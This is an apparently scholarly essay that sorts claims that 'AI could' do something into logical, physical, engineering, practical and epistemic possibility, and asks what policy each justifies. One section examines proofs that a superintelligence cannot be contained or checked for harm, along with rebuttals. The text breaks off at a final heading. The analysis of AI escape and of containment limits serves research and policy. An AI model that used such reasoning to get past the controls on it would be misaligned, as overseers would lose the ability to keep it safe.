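# Kinds of Possibility in Arguments about AI Risk, and What Each One Justifies

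## Four meanings of "AI could do this"

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on a claim about what AI could do, such as designing its own successors or helping someone make a weapon. People use these claims to ask for research money, inspections of AI companies, and sometimes laws that forbid a kind of AI. But someone who says that AI could do something may mean only that the idea makes sense, or may mean that a particular company will be able to do it within two years. The second claim needs far more evidence than the first and supports far more action.

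Philosophers study this looseness as part of modality, the theory of what can and what must be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot happen, each true on some reading. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. Building a faster plane would make the second sentence false but wouldn't affect the other two. In another example from the entry, Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees, but adds that he couldn't have left, since he had promised to meet her. They don't contradict each other, because they are using "could" in different senses. Two people arguing about what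 AI could do can easily do the same without noticing.

### Four kinds, one inside another

Four kinds of possibility matter most for claims about technology. Something is logically possible if it involves no logical or mathematical contradiction, so a square circle is logically impossible. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to do it. Chao's *Types of Possibilities* gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which involves no contradiction but would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Theoretical engineering possibility also requires that known science support a design or route by which people could build the thing, even if nobody can build it yet. Near-term practical possibility, the most demanding kind, requires that identifiable actors could do the thing within a few years, with the money, skill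 and equipment they have or can get.

Theoretical engineering possibility is probably the least familiar of the four, and the usual example is the rocket. In the early 20th century, nobody had the metalworking or the engineering experience to build a large aerospace vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that the engineers who had studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this kind of study exploratory engineering. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him crediting the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with having applied it a century ago. Ordinary design work ends in a product, but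 LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* defines exploratory design as ending in an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce.

Rocket history also shows that each stricter kind of possibility requires the looser ones. The laws of nature already allowed orbital flight in 1600, but nobody had the science to design a rocket that could do it. By the early 20th century a design existed on paper. By the mid-1950s two governments had the money and factories to try it, and Sputnik went up in 1957. The claim "people could reach orbit" became true in more senses over time and stayed true in the earlier ones.

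It has to work that way. Whatever someone can do in the next few years has a workable route. Whatever has a workable route breaks no law of nature, and whatever the laws of nature allow contains no contradiction. None of these steps runs backwards. (There is one wrinkle. People sometimes get a technique working before any theory explains it, and much of modern AI came about like that. So "known science" has to include tested know-how as well as theory, or else a thing could be practical without counting as an engineering possibility.)

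This ordering shows which of the four senses a piece of evidence settles. A proof that an idea contradicts itself defeats the claim in all four senses, and a working machine establishes it in all four. Showing that physics permits something leaves open whether anyone knows how to build it. Claims about what engineers could design or what a company could do soon need a date, because the answers keep changing. What logic and physics allow stays the same, although our knowledge of it changes.

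### One sentence, read four ways

One example is the sentence "AI could do AI research without human help." *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses "AI research and development (R&D)" to mean all the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including safety work. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to pursue, run experiments, look after training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) and analyse the results. "Without human help" then means that AI does all of this, including choosing what to work on, with nobody stepping in.

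That is a much stronger claim than that AI is useful to researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI can reinforce this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

On the logical reading, the sentence means only that the idea contains no contradiction. Someone could make it false by definition, by insisting that "research" means something only people do, or that any system humans built has already had human help. A serious refutation would be a mathematical proof that no program can carry out some step that research needs. The best reason to think no such proof exists comes from the physical reading, because anything physics allows is also free of contradiction.

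On the physical reading, the sentence means that the laws of nature permit a machine to do the whole job. Human brains are physical systems that already do AI research, so no law of nature rules out the research itself. To show that the sentence is false on this reading, someone would have to find a law that allows brain tissue to do the work but prevents every possible machine from doing it. People who believe that human thought depends on something outside physics will reject the first step of this argument, but most people in the debate don't believe that. Chao's textbook chapter likewise says that developing AI is logically and physically possible and that the hurdles are technological.

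Real disagreement starts with the engineering reading, which is true if known methods, scaled up or combined, offer a route to a system that does everything. One partial prototype is The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which generates research ideas, writes and runs the code, analyses the data, writes the paper and then reviews it. It started from human-supplied code templates in one setting and searched more widely without them in another. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that workshops can be laxer than the main conference.

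A stronger result came from Anthropic in April 2026. The company gave a group of its Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges.

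Judgement about which problems deserve the effort is missing. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce that judgement. If they can't, the engineering reading is false until someone has a new idea and can show that it works.

The practical reading has to specify who could do it and when. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says that, for now, people decide what needs doing and the agents take on bounded pieces of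 it.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. They conclude that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", which is much weaker than predicting it. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

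Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" in a post that Scientific American quoted. Another critic in the same article, Giansiracusa, thought things might or might not speed up.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months makes it rash to call the practical reading false. But the measure counts work done under high-level human supervision, which the sentence rules out, so even a score of 100% would leave a person in charge. The practical reading would be clearly true if a named laboratory could run the full cycle, from choosing a question to producing a better model, without human direction. It would be false if no laboratory could do this in the next few years, whether because AI's judgement stayed poor or because the computing power was unavailable.

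All four readings leave open how fast AI would improve afterwards. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which advances that would otherwise take years happen within months or less. That is a further claim, because AI could do all the research while scarce computing power or slow training runs kept progress at an ordinary pace.

### Ignorance and odds

People often say "it's possible" to mean that nothing we know rules it out, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that it may rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather. Epistemic possibility describes our knowledge, so it isn't a fifth kind of feasibility alongside the other four. It also varies from person to person, since someone with better evidence may be able to rule out something that others can't.

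Something can be epistemically possible even if it is impossible. Gold has atomic number 79, meaning each atom has 79 protons, and on a widely held view a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold. On that view, "Gold has atomic number 78" could never have been true, but before anyone had done the chemistry, no evidence ruled it out.

Sometimes the speaker hasn't even used the evidence they already have. Someone who says 391 could be prime without trying to divide it is describing a limit of their own reasoning, since 391 is 17 times 23. The forum post *Beware arguments from possibility* imagines a debater, Bob, who draws sweeping conclusions from the premise that some theory is possible. When questioned, Bob says only that the theory sounds plausible to him, which describes his own thinking and doesn't support his conclusions.

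Epistemic possibility also grows with ignorance. Gyenis (2025) explains in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* that every proposition is epistemically possible for someone with no evidence at all. So "for all we know, AI will soon do AI research by itself" may be true largely because outsiders can't see inside the companies, which hold much of the relevant data, according to Chan and colleagues. This is a good reason to seek that data, but it isn't evidence of what the data would show.

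Probability differs from possibility because it comes in degrees, whereas something is either possible or not in any given sense. Gyenis gives the example of someone who glances at a partner asleep in bed and looks again two seconds later. Under quantum mechanics, there is a nonzero probability that the partner will by then be levitating above the bed, so levitation is physically possible. But the probability is so small that nothing of the kind would happen in the entire history of the universe.

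Even in the most practical sense of "could", possible does not mean probable. A company may be able to do something and decide against it. Anthropic describes AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable", and says that what happens depends partly on people's choices. We can also reasonably put a probability on a possibility claim, such as a 30% chance that known methods are enough for fully automated research. That figure is not the chance that anyone will carry out such research, still less the chance that harm will follow.

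The levitating sleeper also shows why philosophers disagree about how to define physical possibility. On what Gyenis calls the received view, a state of affairs is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of a given theory. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, instead holds that the possible is what our evidence positively allows. A completely empty universe is possible on the received view under most physical theories, but not on Norton's view, because all our evidence comes from a universe with things in it. Norton says that physical possibility is the same as his evidence-based kind. Gyenis replies that this can't be right on the received view, but thinks Norton's notion fits working physicists' intuitions better. The definition of physical possibility given earlier follows the received view, which is the easier test to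 pass, so passing it shows little.

### Research, funding, monitoring and binding rules

Accepting one of these claims about AI does not settle what to do about it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an argument that jumps straight from "this can happen" to a conclusion about action a mere possibility argument. A possibility claim justifies a response only if, together with other stated premises, it gives sufficient reason for that response. The possible responses fall roughly into four groups, which differ in what they cost, whom they force to act and how easily people can undo them.

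Research means finding out whether the claim is true and what would help if it were. It is usually cheap, it forces nobody to do anything, and researchers can drop the question if it stops looking fruitful. Funding commits larger sums to a purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments pay independent organisations to measure how automated AI R&D has become. A funder can end a grant, but the money already spent is gone.

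Monitoring is a regular watch for signs that the possibility is becoming real. Some AI companies already track their own indicators voluntarily. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, on matters such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. A company that has to report gives up staff time and some secrecy but can carry on with its work. (A legal duty to report is also a binding rule, of a mild sort.)

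Binding rules are legal duties, restrictions or prohibitions backed by penalties. Chan and colleagues mention rules that make adequate safety measures a condition of continued development, and rules that limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They warn that a badly drafted rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Such rules can also delay useful technology, and repealing a bad law does not recover the lost years.

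The order is only rough. A big research programme can cost more than a modest reporting duty, and a voluntary step can be more burdensome than a compulsory one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. A company that slows down by choice may lose a great deal of money, but it can speed up again at any time. A mandatory rule also binds companies that think Pachocki is wrong, so the case for it must withstand their objections. How strong that case must be depends on the downsides of the rule and of waiting.

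## Working out which kind of possibility an argument asserts

People rarely announce which sense of "could" they have in mind, so a reader has to work it out from the wording and from what the speaker goes on to ask for. Five steps usually settle it:

1. Find the modal word, the one that carries the possibility, such as "can", "could" or "might".
2. Fix the capability, the system, the people who would use it and the date.
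3. Name the kind of possibility that the speaker asserts or denies.
4. Name the kind that the conclusion needs.
5. Check whether the two match.

"Might" nearly always means that the speaker can't rule something out. "Can" usually reports an ability. "Could" can mean either, and it often leaves a condition unstated (a laboratory could do it if somebody gave it ten times the computing power). A reader can tell these meanings apart by paraphrasing the claim. If "for all we know, a laboratory will do this" keeps the speaker's meaning, the claim is epistemic. If "a laboratory has the means to do this" is closer, the claim is about feasibility, and we can ask which laboratory and how soon. Some claims about possibility contain no modal verb, such as "0% chance" or "that's science fiction".

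The standard in step 4 depends on what the speaker wants done. A proposal to study whether AI could do AI research without human help requires only that nobody has ruled it out. Someone who demands that a company stop work this year usually assumes that the company could soon build AI that does this. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School makes a similar recommendation for ethics, that the more writers have to speculate about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and hold back from practical advice. That is a sensible default, though some precautions take so little money or effort that a speculative reason is enough.

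### Some statements from late 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The blogger Wennerberg (2026) quotes this in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, along with the next sentence, in which Hubinger puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. That estimate shows that Hubinger means much more than that the event is logically possible, which would be unclear from the first sentence alone because it specifies no system, actor or date. Anyone who gives the event a 10% chance within ten years must think there is a fair chance that somebody will build a capable enough system in that time, that it will do the harm, and that nobody will stop it. But Hubinger draws no conclusion there about what to do. The same 10% could support a research grant or a ban, so a reader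 who takes the remark as a call for a ban is adding that conclusion.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher also quoted by Wennerberg, wrote of "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop you from going about life normally. "Possibility" here means probability. The 20% covers being dead or enslaved, but also collateral damage such as a major war, so it is a mistake to repeat it as a 20% chance of extinction within a year.

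Shlegeris was responding to a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which Wennerberg retells in different terms. The group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to match an AI laboratory's employees, in 2027 on the current path. Wennerberg writes that such a system "could" be used to improve itself, "leading to an uncontrollable intelligence explosion". The conditional forecast thus becomes a "could", followed by a result with no modal word. The forecasters kept the condition, writing that if this happens, "we're in a very bad position".

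Sceptics' arguments need the same reading. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at 0%. Huang called such predictions irresponsible and not grounded in science, and preferred existing laws to new AI regulation. His 0% covers only the years to 2030, so it leaves open what anyone could build by 2040. If he means it to support his view of regulation, it isn't enough, because laws also have to deal with later years and with harms far short of the end of the world. A prediction without scientific grounds deserves doubt, but to call the event impossible, Huang needs something that rules it out.

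A few weeks before giving his 0% figure, Huang said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two remarks are consistent, since a laboratory can lose control of a system without the world ending. But they suggest that his 0% applies to fewer outcomes than it seems to.

Huang also suspects that the AI leaders who issue these warnings have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Suspicion about people's motives is a good reason to check their evidence, but it can't show whether what they warn about is feasible. Huang's company, Nvidia, also has its own interests, because it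 sells AI chips.

The tech critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI products and plays down more ordinary harms. Marx could be denying any of the four kinds of possibility, or none of them. Space rockets were also science fiction in the early 20th century, when engineers already had good reason to think they would work. We can't answer step 3 unless Marx gives a reason for the description.

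The argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is easier to interpret. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, was answering Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Coxon's "might not be here" and Marcus's "is not going to" can both be true, because people often can't rule out things that never happen. The two men disagree about how likely extinction is and how much attention it deserves. Marcus grants that AI carries many real risks.

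Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position rigorously, which makes it harder to judge the sceptics on their best arguments.

### Arguments that rest on "can" alone

Sven Ove Hansson worked out his account of mere possibility arguments during the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nobody knew whether most of the devices in dispute could ever be built, so nobody could put useful probabilities on the dangers. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, writes out the negative version of these arguments, which go straight from "this can happen" to what we should do:

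- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So A should not happen.

In one of his examples, A is developing nanotechnology and B is a new means of mind control. The argument also has a positive version, in which nanotechnology can lead to devices that clear blocked arteries, so we should develop it. People make both kinds of argument about AI, and a 2026 US bill to ban superintelligence uses the words "could lead to".

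Hansson does not think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it can be loaded. He should put it down even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. The argument works because of premises that nobody needs to state. He loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and pulling the trigger would bring no benefit worth the risk.

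Hansson compares the pistol case with one in which those premises fail. Someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices may be toxic after years of use. That is possible, but the devices may also cure diseases better than current treatments do, and stopping the research would lose those cures. Halting AI research resembles the drug case in what it would give up and the pistol case in how final the worst outcome would be, but people who use one comparison tend to leave out the other.

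Another trouble is that anyone can make these arguments without limit. Almost any action can set off social conflicts that end in a war, and so can doing nothing. A possibility that hangs equally over every option gives no reason to choose between them, and Hansson would mostly ignore it. He warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, and against picking the ones that suit a view we already hold. (He offers two tests for weeding out weak cases, which look for opposite effects and for alternative causes.)

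When challenged, people often replace the "can" with a more definite claim. In a dialogue invented by Hansson, a friend tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker retorts that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk, and the friend answers that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. Hubinger's 10% likewise makes his "could" more definite, but it is a personal judgement, whereas the smoking figure comes from counting deaths.

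### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found a related fault in the same debate. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes statements that begin with a technology somebody might develop and end with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical. He calls this "foreshortening" the conditional.

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts today that research can deliver immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. Nordmann wrote that version himself as an illustration, but he also quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

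Nordmann makes two complaints that also apply to AI. The first is that foresight that depends on credulity doesn't deserve to be taken seriously. The second is that ethical concern is scarce, so we shouldn't direct it at incredible futures while present developments need it. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it instead of moving straight to the ethics of life under water.

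Nordmann also applied the charge to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well prove false, so the possibility of human-level AI by then deserves consideration. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as if it made the two outcomes equally likely, and wanted people to think about something that "remains incredible".

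The word "incredible" is harder to defend twenty years later. AI already does part of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and 2050 is still 24 years away. This doesn't make the inference sound, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But Bostrom only asked people to consider a possibility, and the fact that nobody can rule it out is nearly enough to justify that.

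In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists had to avoid speculative scenarios, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance and some of the most important work in ethics would be off limits. She thinks the question of whether a scenario is speculative is a distraction, because effort should go where it protects or produces the most value, which may not be on current or likely issues. Her reply is strong against the complaint that speculation uses up scarce concern. It is weaker against the complaint about foreshortening, since someone who is right to study a remote scenario can still describe it as imminent.

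Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, conceded more to the critics. He proposed calling early speculation about nanotechnology "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics. But he also points out that the ethics of technology always depends on uncertain knowledge of consequences, so he wants ethicists to examine how well supported their assumptions about the future are. Steps 2 and 3 of the reading procedure are a small version of that examination. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) notes that even the critics accept responsible speculation. They mainly object to assessing a technology's consequences in detail when the technology has barely begun to take shape. Urueña (2022) adds that Nordmann overlooks how much kinds of anticipation differ.

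OwnYourAI's *Risks and Realities of Speculative Ethics* summarises an article that applies Nordmann's critique to AI. The article likens fears about AI to the "grey goo" scare, in which self-replicating nanorobots would consume all living matter, and argues that such fears distract from biased data, privacy and accountability. The comparison is a useful warning, but one false alarm is weak evidence that another fear is unfounded. Researchers can already examine AI systems that do part of AI research, whereas they never had a partly working grey goo to examine.

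Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the more thorough case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the money, chips, infrastructure or politics that the predicted systems would depend on. Many papers switched from "AI" to "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) without defining it. They also argue that numerical estimates make such claims seem precise. These points suggest good questions for step 2. However, they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so the review leaves out the AI companies' own reports and nearly all the 2026 evidence on automated research. They also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. That is too sweeping, because a claim that names a laboratory, a task and a year can be publicly shown to be wrong.

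The best answer to the charge is to keep the argument conditional. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, recommends asking what hazards would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained certain abilities, given the institutions we have now. His example is machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would produce discrimination, and he credits them with limiting the harm. Lazar considers it an empirical question whether concern about future risks draws attention away from present ones. His method assumes that transformative AI will resemble current systems and arrive in a world much like ours. He thinks it will, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

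### Three common slides

Arguments that slide from "not ruled out" to "feasible" usually start from a lack of information. For example, outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies, so they may be unable to rule out that the companies can automate their research, but this isn't evidence that the companies can. A claim of feasibility needs positive evidence, such as a design or a system that already does much of the job.

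An argument that moves from "physically possible" to "coming" skips several steps. Even if physics allows a machine to do AI research alone, someone has to find a workable way to build one, and an organisation with the means has to decide to go ahead. In a passage quoted in *From Nano to Quantum*, Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip warned that what is physically possible "is not always technically feasible". Nordmann cites a writer who takes human enhancement from science fiction to the laboratory to the market in half a sentence.

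Trend lines make it easier to mistake what could happen for what will happen. Paralysed patients using brain implants could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. The draft minutes of a workshop projected that, if improvement continued at a similar rate, they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that readers soon forget the "if the trend continues". A straight line through Anthropic's two figures for lightly supervised AI work, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, reaches 100% in late 2027. The trend may continue until then, but extending the line gives no reason to think it will.

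Sceptics more often infer "not possible" from "not possible today". Lazar recalls that it was once plausible to argue that language models had a built-in ceiling, because they used the same amount of computing on every fragment of text, however hard the problem, and tended to carry on down a wrong path once they had started. Reasoning models, which can work at length before answering and go back to an earlier choice, greatly loosened both constraints. The argument applied to only one way of using the models. Similarly, people still chose the research problem in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, but to conclude that AI can't choose research problems, a sceptic needs a reason that will also apply to the next design.

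## Testing claims that rest on logic or physics

Some sceptics argue that mathematics rules out human-level AI, or rules out making it safe. Their opponents often reply that the human brain is already a counterexample. Such arguments can be stronger than any engineering argument, because no amount of money can overcome a theorem or a law of nature, but they tend to apply much more narrowly than people think.

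### Why finding no contradiction proves little

Thinking about a claim and noticing nothing wrong with it is only weak evidence that it is logically possible. An open problem in mathematics, whether P equals NP, is an example. Computer scientists count a problem as easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class whose answers are easy to check. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. We can imagine someone announcing a proof that they are, and just as easily a proof that they aren't, but at least one of those proofs can't exist.

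Experts can miss a contradiction for years. The logician Gottlob Frege had worked for two decades on deriving arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that one of Frege's axioms led to a contradiction. Russell could show this because Frege had stated his axioms precisely. Many claims about AI are too vague for anyone to derive a contradiction from them, so the fact that nobody has done so is almost no evidence that the scenario they describe is possible. An actual example is much better evidence, and so is a good argument that physics permits the scenario.

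A proof of impossibility is much stronger, because it covers every possible attempt. Nobody will find a largest prime number, however good computers get. But such a proof holds only for its terms as defined and under its assumptions, and people who cite one often mean something less precise.

### A harm checker for every program

Suppose people could lock a superintelligence in a box, examine it, and let it act only when that would do no harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that perfect containment of this kind is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can take any program whatever, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. (If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker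 on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.)

The proof about harm turns a harm checker into a halting checker:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm exists. Given any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T with input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out some explicit harmful act.
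4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and does nothing harmful if T runs for ever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops, for any T and I, which Turing proved that no procedure can do. So Harm doesn't exist.

The proof is sound and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Its result is a special case of a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, which covers every property that some programs' behaviour has and other programs' behaviour lacks. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that "being superintelligent" would be such a property, so no general procedure can recognise superintelligence either.

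The proof rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. Predicting what the machine will do then includes determining, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

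The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, accepted the theorem but disputed this assumption. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what that program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

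One of the examples in the original paper now supports CSER's side. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops. No general method can tell whether a given program is a busy beaver. For programs with five internal states, about 40 candidates were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved all of them with a computer-checked proof, which settled the five-state case even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

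The definition of containment leaves another gap, because it requires a control that blocks every harmful run and permits all the others. A control that blocks whatever it can't prove safe would fail this definition, since it would sometimes block harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Such a control might block nearly everything useful. Alfonseca and colleagues say that existing methods for proving programs correct work only on highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. That worry is reasonable, but it is a judgement about engineering that the halting problem doesn't support.

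Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, describes the proof as working "only for arbitrary programs". So the proof doesn't establish that a particular AI system is dangerous, or that it can never be shown to be safe. CSER adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice. That seems a better reason to worry about today's models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Since the theorem rules out a checker that catches every harmful program, a law shouldn't require one, but it can require evidence about a named system.

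### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious argument. It claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become hopelessly large as situations become more complex.

They grant their opponents a lot. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so some program for human-like behaviour exists. The question is whether anybody could find it by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. From these samples Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit,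 that does slightly better than guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description a situation needs. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat 1% by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success also shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

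To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

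Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could feed it the puzzle's examples as if the labels were human behaviour. If a perfect program exists, the method should produce a program that beats chance, and if no short program beats chance, it can't. We could therefore solve the puzzle quickly by running the method many times, testing each result on fresh examples and looking at the best score. So if the puzzle has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method.

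Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call these systems decoys.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found what looks like a fatal gap in the proof. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that nobody has shown to occur in human behaviour. One such pattern is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it. The proof therefore requires a method that can learn every quickly generated pattern, whereas Dr. Ingenia only had to learn the pattern of human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Someone learning to predict people's chess moves, for instance, can rule out every move that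 the rules forbid.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a collection that researchers use to train image recognition. Every step of the proof still holds, so it would follow that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would also imply that a program can't learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

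The proof shows that every learning method fails on some pattern, which computer scientists knew already. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they made so many things easy for Dr. Ingenia. But replacing human behaviour with arbitrary patterns may have made the task harder, so the result doesn't establish a lower bound.

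The proof might be repaired. People can follow almost any set of instructions with pen and paper, so perhaps human behaviour does contain the hard patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people doing long calculations write down their intermediate steps, and that learning is much easier when the learner sees those steps. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make real learning methods suit some kinds of data, as with the networks that learned ImageNet. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite, so learning human behaviour might still be intractable.

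So the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular AI system is human-like, or whether the next one will be. People have to test those systems. Even a repaired version would count against only one way of building AI that thinks like a person. It wouldn't count against the logical or physical possibility of such AI, because van Rooij and colleagues assume from the start that the right program exists.

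### The conjecture that fell in October 2026

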